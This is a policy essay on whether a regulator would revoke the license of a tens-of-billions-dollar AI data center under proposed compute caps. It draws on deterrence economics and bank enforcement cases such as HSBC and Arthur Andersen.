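# Would a regulator revoke the license of a data center worth tens of billions?

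## What a data center license would control and what revoking it would switch off

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that work around the clock for users elsewhere. The largest new ones hold chips specialized for artificial intelligence, and the three biggest in the United States have each cost more than thirty billion dollars. Some people who want governments to limit AI have proposed requiring a license to run so much computing in one place, and revoking it if the operator breaks the limits. Revocation would permanently withdraw the legal permission to operate, and would be the regulator's last penalty. Such licenses exist only as proposals, so no regulator has had to decide whether to revoke one for a site of this size. The answer depends first on what revocation would shut down and on how the law would let an agency revoke the license.

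### What the sites are and what they cost

A licensing law would have to specify whether a license covers one building or a whole campus, since a single license for a campus puts far more at risk than a license for each building. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of AI data centers, counts buildings that run AI chips as one data center if they are within about 10 kilometers of each other and share a hardware owner or facility operator.

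Analysts usually measure data centers in megawatts of IT power, the electricity capacity the computers need, excluding cooling. In late November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2. In August, when the site had 946 megawatts, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its capital cost at $35.8 billion. At the general rate of $38 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the enlarged site would cost about $47 billion.

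Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, had cost $39.3 billion by October, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects $72.9 billion by early 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the cost of a third site, in Abilene, Texas, at $31.2 billion. All of these figures are outside estimates. Epoch derives its cost figures from its power figures, which are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle might have cost $28 billion or $55 billion.

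About two thirds of that money buys servers and network equipment, which age much faster than the building around them. The big cloud companies write this hardware off over five or six years. Fortune (2026) reported an analysis that puts its economic life closer to three years, after which revenue no longer covers the cost of buying, financing and running the chips. An older chip can work perfectly and still lose money, mainly because of competition from newer ones. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports that Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as its predecessor, the H100. However, Fortune (2025) cited a note from the research firm Alpine Macro that called the worry about short chip lives overstated. Digital Citizen, a technology site, also reported rising rents for older Nvidia chips, though a temporary shortage may explain part of that.

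Closing a data center costs twice as much per day if its hardware loses its value over three years rather than six. At Epoch's proportions, New Carlisle holds roughly $27 billion of hardware. If that value falls evenly to zero over three years, each idle day loses about $25 million; if it takes six years, the loss is about $12 million. Switching the machines off saves little on electricity by comparison. For the H100 generation, IFP, a Washington think tank, put a year's electricity at 5% of a year's share of the capital cost, which is why operators try to run close to full capacity day and night.

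### Training sites and sites that serve customers

AI developers use these machines for training and inference. Training builds an AI model, in runs that can last months. Inference is running the finished model for users, which happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question or a company's software sends a request to a model. IFP notes that training can go wherever there is enough electricity, while companies are more likely to put inference sites closer to users.

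Closing a site that only trains models would delay the owner's next model. Existing models would keep running elsewhere, and most customers would notice nothing for some time. Closing a site that serves users would cut them off at once, unless the developer could find spare chips elsewhere, and there is not much spare capacity at this scale. If every large site did only one of the two jobs, a regulator could at least start with the training sites.

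Few sites have a single, fixed use. A data center can run many jobs at once or split its machines among several users, and Colossus 2 does work for Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself. Its older neighbor Colossus 1, a $12.9 billion site, switched entirely to one outside customer in May 2026, when Anthropic contracted for all of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Use also changes as chips age. The trade publication SiliconANGLE describes a typical chip as spending its first two years on training, the next two on inference for live users, and the last two on batch jobs that can wait. On that pattern, a site licensed as a training facility would be serving many everyday users by its third year, when its hardware would have lost much of its value.

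Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing capacity probably serves something other than frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, which are the systems the caps are meant to address. Outsiders often cannot tell who uses a given site, or how much of it, because the rental contracts are secret. A licensing agency would need the power to demand that information before it could guess what a closure would interrupt.

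### Why a cap on computation leads to licensed sites

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train or run an AI system. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a detailed version in 2025. *How to not build AGI*, a section of his *Keep the Future Human*, argues that a government can limit computation much more easily than it can judge each program. Anyone can copy software across a border for free, but the chips for advanced AI are scarce and expensive, only a handful of companies can make them, and inspectors can count them.

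*Keep the Future Human* proposes in its *Appendixes* that no one be allowed to train a model with more than 10^27 operations in total, or run one at more than 10^20 operations per second. Companies would have to register any training run above 10^25 operations with a US agency. Any cluster of closely linked chips capable of 10^18 operations per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on the cluster's use and its requests for more computation.

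At its theoretical peak, Colossus 2 could have reached the training limit in about five days with the chips it held in August, and in about four with those it held by late November. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so a couple of weeks is more realistic. The site's August peak was 22 times the limit for running a single system, so under that limit it could have served many models at once but could not have used its full computing power for one. The threshold for remote permission is far lower, at about 500 H100 chips. At IFP's figure of $45,000 per chip, building included, a cluster that size costs about $23 million, so the same rule would cover a modest research cluster and a $47 billion campus.

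A cap means little if someone can assemble a large cluster in secret, so a government that adopts one has to forbid big concentrations of chips unless it can monitor them. Aguirre's governor would release computation in small amounts, and a cluster that ran out would need remote permission to continue. Engineers would build this on expiring chip licenses, which are cryptographic permissions that a chip needs for full operation and that lapse unless renewed. Aguirre does not call the remote permission a site license, and the licenses he does propose apply to AI systems, in tiers that rise with their capability. But the permission would function as a site license, because a large cluster could not run without it.

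In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield proposes something closer to licensing the data center itself. Governments would let a company gather a very large number of advanced chips only if it complied with rules on reporting, security and risk assessment. Auditors would later receive usage reports from the largest data centers and might inspect the sites. He expected such rules to affect five to ten very large companies. Having so few licensees would make the regulator's job simpler, but their size would make it harder.

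### What the proposals leave out about penalties

Both plans are less detailed on enforcement. Aguirre's appendix on the caps prohibits anything above them and describes how hardware would report its use, but it includes no fines, suspensions or revocations. He puts penalties in a separate appendix on liability. Under that plan, developers and operators of highly capable, general and autonomous AI would be liable for harm without proof of fault, executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order a halt to dangerous work. Belfield would have governments stop a training run that broke the rules. He writes that the companies behind it, both labs and data centers, "may incur sanctions" according to their culpability, but he does not name the sanctions. Some treaty proposals do list permanent revocation among a national regulator's powers.

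Aguirre's and Belfield's plans don't specify whether a data center's owner would lose its license if a developer renting its chips exceeded the training limit. The owner may have had no way of knowing, because Aguirre's definition of training compute also counts the computation behind any larger model that supplied synthetic training data. That computation may have happened on another company's machines. The plans also don't specify what would happen to the other tenants, or whether anyone would be allowed to keep the site running for them during the dispute.

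### Four ways to withdraw permission

Revocation is the harshest of the legal options because it has no end date. A suspension withdraws permission temporarily, either for the whole site or for a single activity, such as training above a certain size. With non-renewal, the agency declines to issue another license when a fixed-term one runs out. The operator still loses permission to run the site, but keeps it until the license expires.

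Refusing a new license, unlike revoking an existing one, would not shut down any running machines. At New Carlisle, it would block an expansion that Epoch values at about $34 billion. Amazon and Anthropic would lose capacity they had planned on, but nobody now using the site would lose service. A refusal would also come before all the money had been spent. Data centers already need local permits for construction, water and air quality, so their builders are used to public authorities being able to delay the next building.

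### How a US agency would have to proceed

No federal agency now issues a license of this kind, so Congress would have to create one. Unless Congress wrote special rules, the agency would be subject to section 558 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, part of the general law on how federal agencies act. An agency may impose only the sanctions that a statute authorizes. If Congress authorized only revocation, the agency could not impose a fine or a partial shutdown instead, even if it thought revocation was too severe.

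Before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, the agency must tell the licensee in writing which facts or conduct might justify doing so, and then give it an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance." A licensee with a faulty meter or a late report can fix the problem and keep its license. It is less clear what compliance would mean after a training run has exceeded the limit, because the computation can't be undone. The operator could promise not to do it again and perhaps delete the model.

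The law waives the notice and the second chance if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A run of 10^27 operations takes planning, so an agency would often argue that the violation was willful. The operator would answer that it had miscounted, which might be true under a definition that also counts operations from other companies' earlier models.

The Constitution also requires fair procedure. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect that a court could require a hearing before the government terminates an AI company's license. They rely on *Bell v. Burson*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether the driver was likely to be at fault. Courts make an exception for emergencies, such as letting officials seize diseased food before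 a hearing, and Mark and Scher think a dangerous AI model would qualify. Their argument is about models, but it also supports ordering a dangerous computation to stop while it is running, without a prior hearing. It gives much less support for permanently closing a campus that way, because there is usually time for a hearing once the computation has stopped.

They also suggest that licenses should expire unless renewed, so that a company never gains a claim to operate indefinitely. This is sensible, but section 558 reduces the benefit. If the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal in good time, the old license stays in force until the agency makes a final decision. An operator with a long enough renewal application could keep running well past the expiry date while the agency reviewed it. Congress can change this rule for data centers, but only through a statute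 that does so expressly.

After the agency decides, the operator can sue. A lawsuit does not automatically stop a revocation, but section 705 of the same title lets the court postpone it while the case is pending. Judges weigh the operator's chance of winning, whether it would suffer harm that no later ruling could repair, the harm to others, and the public interest. Lost money alone usually does not count as irreparable unless it threatens the survival of the business, so Amazon might have a weaker case on that point than a small company with one heavily mortgaged site. The harm to customers who would lose service strengthens either company's case.

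Litigation of this sort can easily take a year. On the three-year view of chip life, that is a third of the hardware's value. If the court stays the revocation, the operator keeps earning through the chips' most profitable period and gives up a much older site if it loses. Without a stay, the operator may win and get back a site full of outdated chips. Mark and Scher add that a company that has spent large sums on development may claim compensation from the government under the Fifth Amendment, which bars taking property without payment. They leave open how strong such claims would be.

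### Who loses when a site closes

The owner of the chips takes the first loss and has few ways to reduce it. The chips are hard to sell because a buyer needs power, cooling and skilled staff, and the companies that have those are mostly the ones with chips to sell, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. Under a licensing law, a buyer would also need a licensed site with room for the chips.

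Lenders would also be exposed to losses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they have to fund more of their construction from reserves or outside financing. A lender that had accepted the chips as collateral would be trying to sell them in the same thin market.

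Revoking a license would also affect companies that had no part in the violation. According to Epoch AI, Crusoe built the Abilene site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Oracle would be left with idle hardware if OpenAI broke a cap there, and OpenAI would lose what Epoch expects to be its largest cluster if Oracle broke a reporting rule. Anthropic faces the same risk at both Memphis sites, where another AI developer would hold the permissions it depends on. A revocation could also disrupt businesses that have built OpenAI's or Anthropic's models into their own products, and most of these businesses don't know which data center handles their requests.

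Government agencies also buy AI services, and like other customers they would lose any that ran on the closed machines. The main difference is that a military or intelligence agency could object from inside the government, possibly before the regulator had announced anything.

The local losses would last longest. A power plant typically takes longer to pay for itself than an AI data center stays useful, IFP points out, so whoever built generation for a site could still be repaying the loan well after the site shut down. Construction workers would lose work on the next phase. The town would lose tax revenue, though less than the price of the site suggests if officials had granted a tax abatement to attract it, as they did for Crusoe's Goodnight data center in Texas.

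## When a threat to revoke a license is believed

An operator might conclude that no agency would ever order a closure, because so many people would lose from it. A threat to revoke a license is credible if the licensee expects the regulator to carry it out. Economists have studied such threats since the 1950s. Their results reduce to two conditions, one for an operator deciding whether to cheat and one for a regulator deciding whether to punish.

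### The operator's calculation

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the usual starting point, assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more by doing so than by spending their time and money some other way. The deterrent depends on both the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. For someone indifferent to risk, a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine is as bad as a guaranteed fine of $100,000.

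This reasoning seems to favor revocation. Catching offenders takes inspectors, investigators and courts, so a government could halve the chance of conviction, double the penalty and deter the same offenders for less money. An agency with a handful of inspectors and the power to close a huge site would be an extreme version of this. But Becker also noted that a fine only moves money from the offender to the public, while most other punishments hurt bystanders too. He wrote the social cost of a punishment as b times its cost to the offender, with b about zero for fines and above one for imprisonment. Revocation, like imprisonment, has a b above one. If closing a site costs the owner $30 billion and its customers another $15 billion, b is 1.5.

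Becker's convicted offenders always receive their punishment. In licensing, an agency may prove a violation and still leave the license alone, so the calculation needs another probability. An operator that cares only about money will comply if

p(F + qL) ≥ G

Here p is the chance that the agency detects the violation, F is the fine it then imposes, and q is the chance that it goes on to revoke the license. L is the operator's loss from revocation, and G is its gain from cheating.

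*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies nearly the same inequality to data protection in India. In its example, a company can save 100 million rupees a year by ignoring the rules, but risks a 2.5 billion rupee fine and 1 billion in lost reputation. Complying is cheaper once the combined chance of a breach, detection and punishment passes 2.9%, so the regulator mostly needs to get better at detection. The example has no separate q, which is reasonable for a fine, because a regulator can collect it without cutting off anyone's service, but much less reasonable for a revocation.

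### An example with a $30 billion site

Suppose a company has just opened a $30 billion site and writes it off evenly over five years, or about $16.4 million a day. It could make $2 billion by training a model above the compute cap. The agency has an even chance of noticing, and the fine is $100 million. The fine alone has an expected cost of $50 million, a fortieth of the gain.

If the agency might also revoke the license, the company stands to lose another $30 billion. Let q be the chance, in the company's view, that the agency will revoke after catching it. The company complies if 0.5 × (0.1 + 30q) is at least 2, which requires q to be at least about 0.13. The threat can therefore make cheating unprofitable even if the company thinks revocation is unlikely.

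A 60-day suspension would not deter the company from cheating, even if the agency were certain to impose it if it caught the company. The idle time would cost the company about $1 billion. With the fine added and a 50% chance of escaping both, the expected cost is $0.54 billion. The suspension would have to last about 237 days to be a deterrent.

| Penalty after detection | Cost to the company if imposed | Chance of imposition | Expected cost, with a $0.1 billion fine and p = 0.5 | Deters a $2 billion gain? |
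|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | none beyond the fine | n/a | $0.05 billion | No |
| 60-day suspension | $1.0 billion | certain | $0.54 billion | No |
| 240-day suspension | $3.9 billion | certain | $2.02 billion | Yes |
| Revocation | $30 billion | 5% | $0.8 billion | No |
| Revocation | $30 billion | 13% | $2.0 billion | Yes |

So a penalty can be too small to deter a company even if everyone expects it, and an unlikely penalty can work if it is large enough. An unlikely penalty has no effect only if the company is sure that the agency is bluffing, because q is then zero and the size of L makes no difference.

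The 13% figure depends heavily on the detection rate. If the agency catches every violation, a q of about 6% is enough to deter the company. If it catches one in ten, q has to be 66%, and below a detection rate of about 7% even certain revocation would not deter the company. The required q also rises as the site ages, reaching about 33% after three years, when only $12 billion of the site's value is left to lose. The building and its power supply would keep some resale value, which lowers L, while the loss of the profits the company had expected beyond its costs would raise it.

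### Why a regulator might not go through with it

The example assumes a value for q, but a real operator has to estimate it from the regulator's interests. Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, looked at threats that would hurt both sides, such as a driver's threat to ram a car that won't give way. If the other driver yields, the driver who made the threat loses nothing. If the other driver doesn't yield, the threat has already failed as a deterrent, and carrying it out would only add a crash. The person making such a threat therefore has no reason to carry it out, either before or after the other driver decides.

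A regulator in this position will revoke only if

H + R > D

where H is the harm that closing the site would prevent, R is what the regulator gains in reputation with everyone it supervises, and D is the damage from the closure. The operator's q is then its estimate of the chance that this inequality will hold. Suppose closing the site does $12 billion of damage and prevents $4 billion of harm. The reputation has to be worth more than $8 billion. If a similar violation elsewhere would also do $4 billion of harm, the revocation must prevent more than two of them to be worthwhile.

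Governments run into the same difficulty with promises that they later prefer to break. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government can announce that it will never build dams there. But people know that once there are enough houses, it will be sensible for the government to protect them, so they build houses anyway and the army engineers then build the dams.

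Kydland and Prescott showed this with a two-period model. In the first period, people act on what they expect the government to do in the second. When the second period comes, those actions are in the past, so the government picks the best policy for the situation it finds. It ignores how people's expectations of that policy shaped what they did earlier. The result is worse than the best available plan, unless expectations did not influence the earlier actions or those actions did not affect welfare. This happens even though each government weighs the future correctly, because it has no reason to protect a plan whose main benefit came from people believing it beforehand.

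A data center that hospitals and banks have come to rely on is in much the same position as the houses in the flood example. The government does best by promising, before anyone builds the data center, to close it after a serious violation, but once a violation happens, the government may do best by keeping it open. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a short explanation of the flood example, adds that the public learns from past bailouts and stops believing new promises. Operators would likewise learn to doubt the threat of revocation the first time an agency failed to carry it out.

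### Tying the regulator's hands

A threat is hard to believe when the person making it can later choose not to carry it out, so Schelling looked for ways to give up that choice in advance. The person can stake a reputation on the threat, take on a legal obligation to carry it out, or hand the matter to an agent who is paid to carry it out and bears none of the damage. In each case the trigger should be precise, because if the limits are vague, both sides will have an interest in deciding that nobody crossed them.

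Kydland and Prescott favored simple rules, so that everyone notices when a government departs from them. They also favored procedures that make the rules slow to change, such as having a law take effect only two years after Congress passes it. A licensing statute on this model might require revocation after a third training run above the cap and delay any amendment by two years. An operator caught exceeding the cap could lobby for a softer law, but that law would take effect too late to help it.

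Strict rules have drawbacks too. The flat "no bailout" rule that the St. Louis Fed considered would deny help even to a family on a river that almost never floods. A mandatory revocation rule would similarly close a site over a violation caused by a tenant's bad estimate. People also find ways around rules they think are too harsh. *Responsive Regulation* (Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, 1992) cites research showing that juries acquit when they find the mandatory sentence excessive, and that many police officers won't arrest drunk drivers who face mandatory prison. An inspector who knew that one more recorded violation would shut a $30 billion site might find a reason not to record it, in which case the law would have raised q but lowered p.

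Schelling later showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat can work even if punishment is only possible, not certain. He set the gain from defying a threat that isn't carried out at 1 and the loss if it is carried out at X, and found that the chance of punishment must exceed 1/(1 + X). The data center condition adds imperfect detection and a fine to this formula. With perfect detection and no fine, the $30 billion loss minus the $2 billion gain leaves a net loss of $28 billion. This is 14 times the gain, so X is 14 and the chance of revocation must exceed one in fifteen.

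The regulator also has a reason to keep the chance of revocation low, because some licensees will defy any threat, through stubbornness or misunderstanding. Suppose one licensee in ten would break the cap regardless, and each closure harms the public 20 times as much as one licensee's compliance benefits it. If we count that benefit as 1, certain revocation produces an average benefit of 0.9 per licensee and an average harm of 2, a net loss of 1.1. A 13% chance of revocation reduces the harm to 0.26, for a net gain of 0.64, assuming that 13% is still enough to deter the other nine.

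However, a regulator can't create this chance of revocation by announcing that it "may" revoke. Schelling observed that someone who says "may" admits that the choice is still his, and the other side will guess how he would make it. The uncertainty has to come from something the regulator doesn't control. That could be an independent tribunal that judges the evidence for itself, or a private right to sue that lets a rival or a neighbor start the case.

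### Milder penalties and the one at the top

Ayres and Braithwaite approached the problem by adding milder penalties below revocation, with the regulator moving to the next one if the last one fails. They drew these graduated sanctions as a pyramid because they thought a regulator should spend most of its effort at the bottom. The steps are persuasion, a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, a shutdown or suspended license, and finally permanent revocation. They offered this version for workplace safety, pollution and nursing homes and thought it unsuitable for banks, though they cared more about the pyramid's shape than the particular steps.

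In their view, an agency whose only power is to revoke a license is in a weak position. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that a regulator could do it only for the most extraordinary offenses, and the stations know it. A very strict law can therefore lead to very little regulation. In the terms used above, L is enormous and q is close to zero for every ordinary violation.

The threat of revocation is supposed to make the milder penalties work. A company has more reason to answer a warning letter if ignoring it leads to a fine, and more reason to pay the fine if refusing leads to a suspension. Without the threat of a harsher penalty, a company can bargain for as long as possible, since every month of talks postpones the cost of compliance. Trying milder penalties first also makes revocation easier to use. By then the operator has refused several chances to comply, so the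 regulator can expect more harm from leaving the data center open and less public sympathy for the operator. US law already requires part of this sequence, since regulators must give most licensees notice and a chance to comply before revoking a license.

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the more severe the top penalty is, the less often a regulator needs to punish anyone. They called agencies that had enormous powers but regulated gently "benign big guns." A study of 96 Australian regulators had found a group of such agencies. Australia's central bank could take over other banks, and the oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig at extraordinary cost, but these agencies almost never used such powers.

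Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the Australian data could not measure whether those agencies achieved more compliance than others. A regulator might also leave a power unused because it is timid or too close to the industry. Braithwaite's earlier version of the argument, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, left open how far a regulator could get by bluffing. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* later rejected the benign big gun as a general theory, based on evidence that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds more often than armed struggle. That evidence has little bearing on licenses, but it does show that adding a harsher last resort doesn't always help.

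Revoking the license of a larger data center does more damage to both the owner and the public, and the public damage makes revocation less likely. A harsher top penalty deters more only if the chance of revocation doesn't fall faster than the owner's loss rises. If doubling a site from $30 billion to $60 billion cuts the chance of revocation from 20% to 5%, the owner's expected loss after detection falls from $6 billion to $3 billion, so the threat is weaker for the larger site.

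### Repeated dealings

A regulator that will deal with the same companies for decades has more reason to carry out a threat, even a damaging one. Schelling compared a private driver with an insurance company when each threatens to sue after an accident. The insurer is more convincing, because it will handle thousands of later accidents and a reputation for backing down would hurt it in those. An AI licensing agency would have far fewer cases, since it would oversee perhaps five to ten companies by Belfield's estimate. But each company would follow every case closely, and a single revocation might change how all the others behave.

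Ayres and Braithwaite thought an agency might gain a great deal from winning one famous case with political support. They also warned that an agency that rarely uses its largest power can lose its authority the first time it tries, through a defeat in court or a political retreat. A new agency might therefore do well to start with a small site and a flagrant violation, where D is low and R is at its highest.

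Schelling advised dividing a large threat into small ones. A recipient may not believe a donor country's threat to end all aid, but the donor can cut the aid a little after each misuse of funds, and the first few cuts make the later ones believable. Suspensions of 60, 120 and 240 days would divide the threat against the $30 billion site in the same way. But the first two violations would still be profitable if the company judged each one separately.

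Frequent punishment can also make violations harder to find. Braithwaite watched inspectors in mines and nursing homes and found that staff told the friendly ones where to look. Much of what happens inside a data center can't be seen from outside, so an agency that treated every operator as an enemy might lose some of its best sources of information.

### Political override

So far the regulator has been a single decision maker, but in practice others can stop it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agency decides to revoke, a 50% chance that no president, governor or legislature prevents it, and a 50% chance that the courts uphold it. If these are independent, q is 12.5%, slightly below what the example needs. The operator keeps its license if it wins at any one of these stages.

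An operator that can't persuade the agency will appeal to someone who can overrule it. Schelling noticed that many commitments only change whom the other side has to bargain with. A house buyer might bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than a certain price, but the seller can then pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. Similarly, if a statute removes an agency's discretion, the operator will go to Congress or the White House. Disputes over Colossus 2 and over a pause on permits in Texas have already raised the question of political override. The commitment is stronger if reaching the third party is slow or expensive, which is the advantage of a two-year delay on amendments.

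Override by elected officials can sometimes help the regulator make its threat believable. If an official publicly demands a revocation, the agency may find it embarrassing to settle for less. Schelling described a similar constraint on union leaders, who stirred up their members before wage talks so that they would lose their own jobs if they accepted a low offer.

### Operators that make themselves indispensable

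Under the regulator's condition, an operator that doesn't want to comply or hide the violation can instead raise D. A firm is too big to fail if its closure would do so much damage that people expect the government to prevent it. A data center could reach that point by signing up hospitals, emergency services and military users, perhaps at a discount. Suppose H and R together are worth $12 billion. Raising the damage from $10 billion to $15 billion would then make revocation irrational for the regulator, and it might cost the operator very little.

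Schelling described the military equivalent, in which a country stations a small force that can't escape, so that an attacker has to start a larger war to remove it. A data center can gain similar protection without anyone intending it, because operators want important customers anyway and each customer chooses the service for its own reasons. In the same way, a government that might leave one house on a flood plain unprotected will protect a town.

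Kydland and Prescott noted that a law against building on the flood plain would avoid the problem, because the government could act before there was anything to rescue. A licensing agency could likewise act before a site opens, by requiring essential customers to keep a working backup elsewhere or by limiting how much of any one public service a single site may carry. These rules would make operation somewhat more expensive, but they would lower D and so make every later threat easier to believe.

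### Violations that cannot be undone

Under graduated sanctions, the regulator cooperates first, punishes a violation and forgives the company once it complies. Giving a second chance works poorly if the first serious violation produces a dangerous model that someone then copies to another country.

In that case H is small even though the violation was terrible, because the harm has already spread and closing the site prevents little of it. The regulator would revoke the license mostly to protect its reputation and prevent further violations. The company may also gain more from cheating than the loss of any license can offset. With even odds of detection, the fine and certain revocation threaten an expected loss of at most about $15 billion. A company that expected a decisive lead over its competitors might value the violation at more than that. Criminal penalties for executives would add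 to the threat, but executives who expect to change the world may discount those too.

A company could also break a cap gradually. Schelling warned that if a forbidden act can be done in small steps and the only punishment is a large one, the offender can proceed so slowly that no single step seems to justify the punishment. A company might exceed the training limit by 2%, then 5%, then 10%, and closing a $30 billion site over any of those would look absurd.

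His answer was to set modest penalties for the preparatory steps, even if those steps are harmless. Someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog should penalize each step toward the dog. For a training run, the steps might be linking more chips than the license allows, failing to register the run or switching off a usage meter. An inspector can check for these before the run ends, and the penalties can be small enough that a regulator would impose them.

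Schelling also observed that a landlord can remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. The discomfort grows each day, and the tenants decide when to leave. Expiring chip licenses would put similar pressure on an operator without an order from the regulator. The regulator would still have to resist lobbying to renew the licenses as the expiry date approached.

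## Large banks: charters kept, growth capped

Bank regulators have dealt with indispensable companies for decades. A national bank in the United States operates under a charter, a license that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issues and can revoke after certain crimes. Several of the world's largest banks have admitted serious crimes since 2012, and regulators let all of them keep operating. But regulators ordered two large banks to stop growing, one for more than seven years.

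### HSBC and the decision not to prosecute

In December 2012 HSBC, a London-based bank with a large American subsidiary, admitted that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through it. From 2006 to 2009 the subsidiary gave Mexico its lowest risk rating and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank. HSBC had also sent about $660 million in forbidden payments through US banks for customers in Iran, Cuba, Sudan and other countries under sanctions, after removing names and countries from the payment messages. Its head of compliance warned in 2003 that this could lead to legal action, but the practice continued for three more years.

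The Justice Department could seek to convict HSBC or offer it a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them after a set period if the company pays and reforms. It chose a five-year agreement. HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *HSBC to Pay $1.9 Billion, Gets Monitor and Prosecution Deferred*. One analyst estimated that the total equaled about five weeks of the bank's income. Lanny Breuer, the head of the department's Criminal Division, said in *Assistant Attorney General Lanny Breuer Speaks HSBC Press Conference* that HSBC had also accepted an outside monitor and replaced nearly all its senior managers. Prosecutors charged none of the bank's employees and dropped the case against the bank in 2017.

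A conviction would have put the charter at risk. The U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter*, a section of federal banking law, requires the Comptroller to start proceedings to terminate a national bank's charter and schedule a hearing if a court convicts the bank of money laundering. If the conviction is for breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to watch for and report suspicious transactions, the Comptroller can choose whether to start proceedings. In either case, the Comptroller must then consider what senior executives knew, what controls the bank already had, how far it cooperated, what it has fixed since, and whether the local community would still have enough banking services. A deferred prosecution doesn't trigger these proceedings because it involves no conviction.

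The House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) is the best account of how officials chose. The committee's Republican staff wrote it about a Democratic administration, and the committee never formally adopted it, so its accusations need some caution. But it reproduces Treasury emails from the time, which show that in early September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended asking HSBC to plead guilty to Bank Secrecy Act charges. On September 10 the British finance minister, George Osborne, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that prosecuting such a bank could spread financial panic.

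The next day, American and British officials discussed the case by phone. OCC staff said that a guilty plea would force the Comptroller to decide whether to hold a charter hearing, and that they couldn't rule one out. Officials from Britain's Financial Services Authority described HSBC as the second most important bank in the world for financial stability. They said that even a threat to the charter could cause "a global financial disaster." On November 7, Attorney General Eric Holder met HSBC's executives and offered them the deferred prosecution.

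Even if HSBC had pleaded guilty, it would have been far from losing its charter. Prosecutors were considering only Bank Secrecy Act charges, so the hearing was optional, and the Comptroller could have held one and still let the bank keep its charter. The British officials were worried about what would happen before a decision. Depositors and other banks can withdraw their money in a day, so notice of a hearing might be enough to start a run. Much of the damage D in the regulator's condition from the previous section would then occur before the regulator had decided anything. A data center is less fragile in this respect, because its tenants may look for space elsewhere when they hear of a proceeding but can't move out overnight.

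Nobody seems to have measured D for HSBC. The Justice Department asked the Treasury what a criminal case would do to the financial system, and a Treasury official later testified that his department could not offer "any meaningful assessment." The most alarming forecasts came from the bank's home government and regulator, which had reasons to protect it. A data center regulator without its own estimate would likewise rely on the operator and its largest customers to say how bad a closure would be.

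The offer to HSBC was supposed to be final, with a deadline of November 14, but the bank negotiated for almost another month and won changes. Originally, a failing compliance score voided an executive's entire bonus for the year. In the final version the score "could" void it, and only for senior executives. Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected this, since the bank bargained hardest after the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea.

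In March 2013 Holder told senators that some financial institutions had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might damage the national or even the world economy. After an outcry over banks being "too big to jail," he told a House committee in May that he had been misunderstood and that banks were not too big to jail. The House Financial Services Committee staff concluded that he had misled Congress in May. The emails show that the Justice Department's leaders were strongly considering prosecution, asked what it would do to the bank and the markets, heard frightening answers and then settled. They don't prove that Holder misled Congress, because the department gave the committee no records of its own deliberations.

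A smaller agency, the New York Department of Financial Services, was more willing to threaten a bank's license. In August 2012 it accused Standard Chartered, another British bank, of hiding about $250 billion in transactions with Iran, and ordered the bank to explain why it should keep its state license. The bank's shares plunged, and it settled eight days later for $340 million. New York's regulator was not responsible for financial stability in Europe or Asia, so its threat was easier to believe. Schelling similarly suggested having threats made by an agent who bears none of the damage. According to the Treasury emails, federal officials hurried to finish with HSBC before New York could act. It's unclear what New York would have done if Standard Chartered had refused to pay.

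### Arthur Andersen and the fear of indictment

American prosecutors had learned to fear corporate indictments ten years earlier, from the case of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that hid its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in March 2002 the Justice Department announced an indictment for obstruction of justice. A jury convicted the firm in June. The Securities and Exchange Commission bars convicted felons from auditing public companies, so Andersen gave up that work at the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron.

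In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions. By then, little of the firm was left. Prosecutors concluded that an indictment could destroy a company before trial and that no appeal could bring it back. Deferred prosecution agreements with companies, previously rare, soon became common. Shortly before the HSBC settlement, Breuer said in an interview that prosecutors should ask regulators and experts whether a case would hurt innocent employees or other companies that had done nothing wrong.

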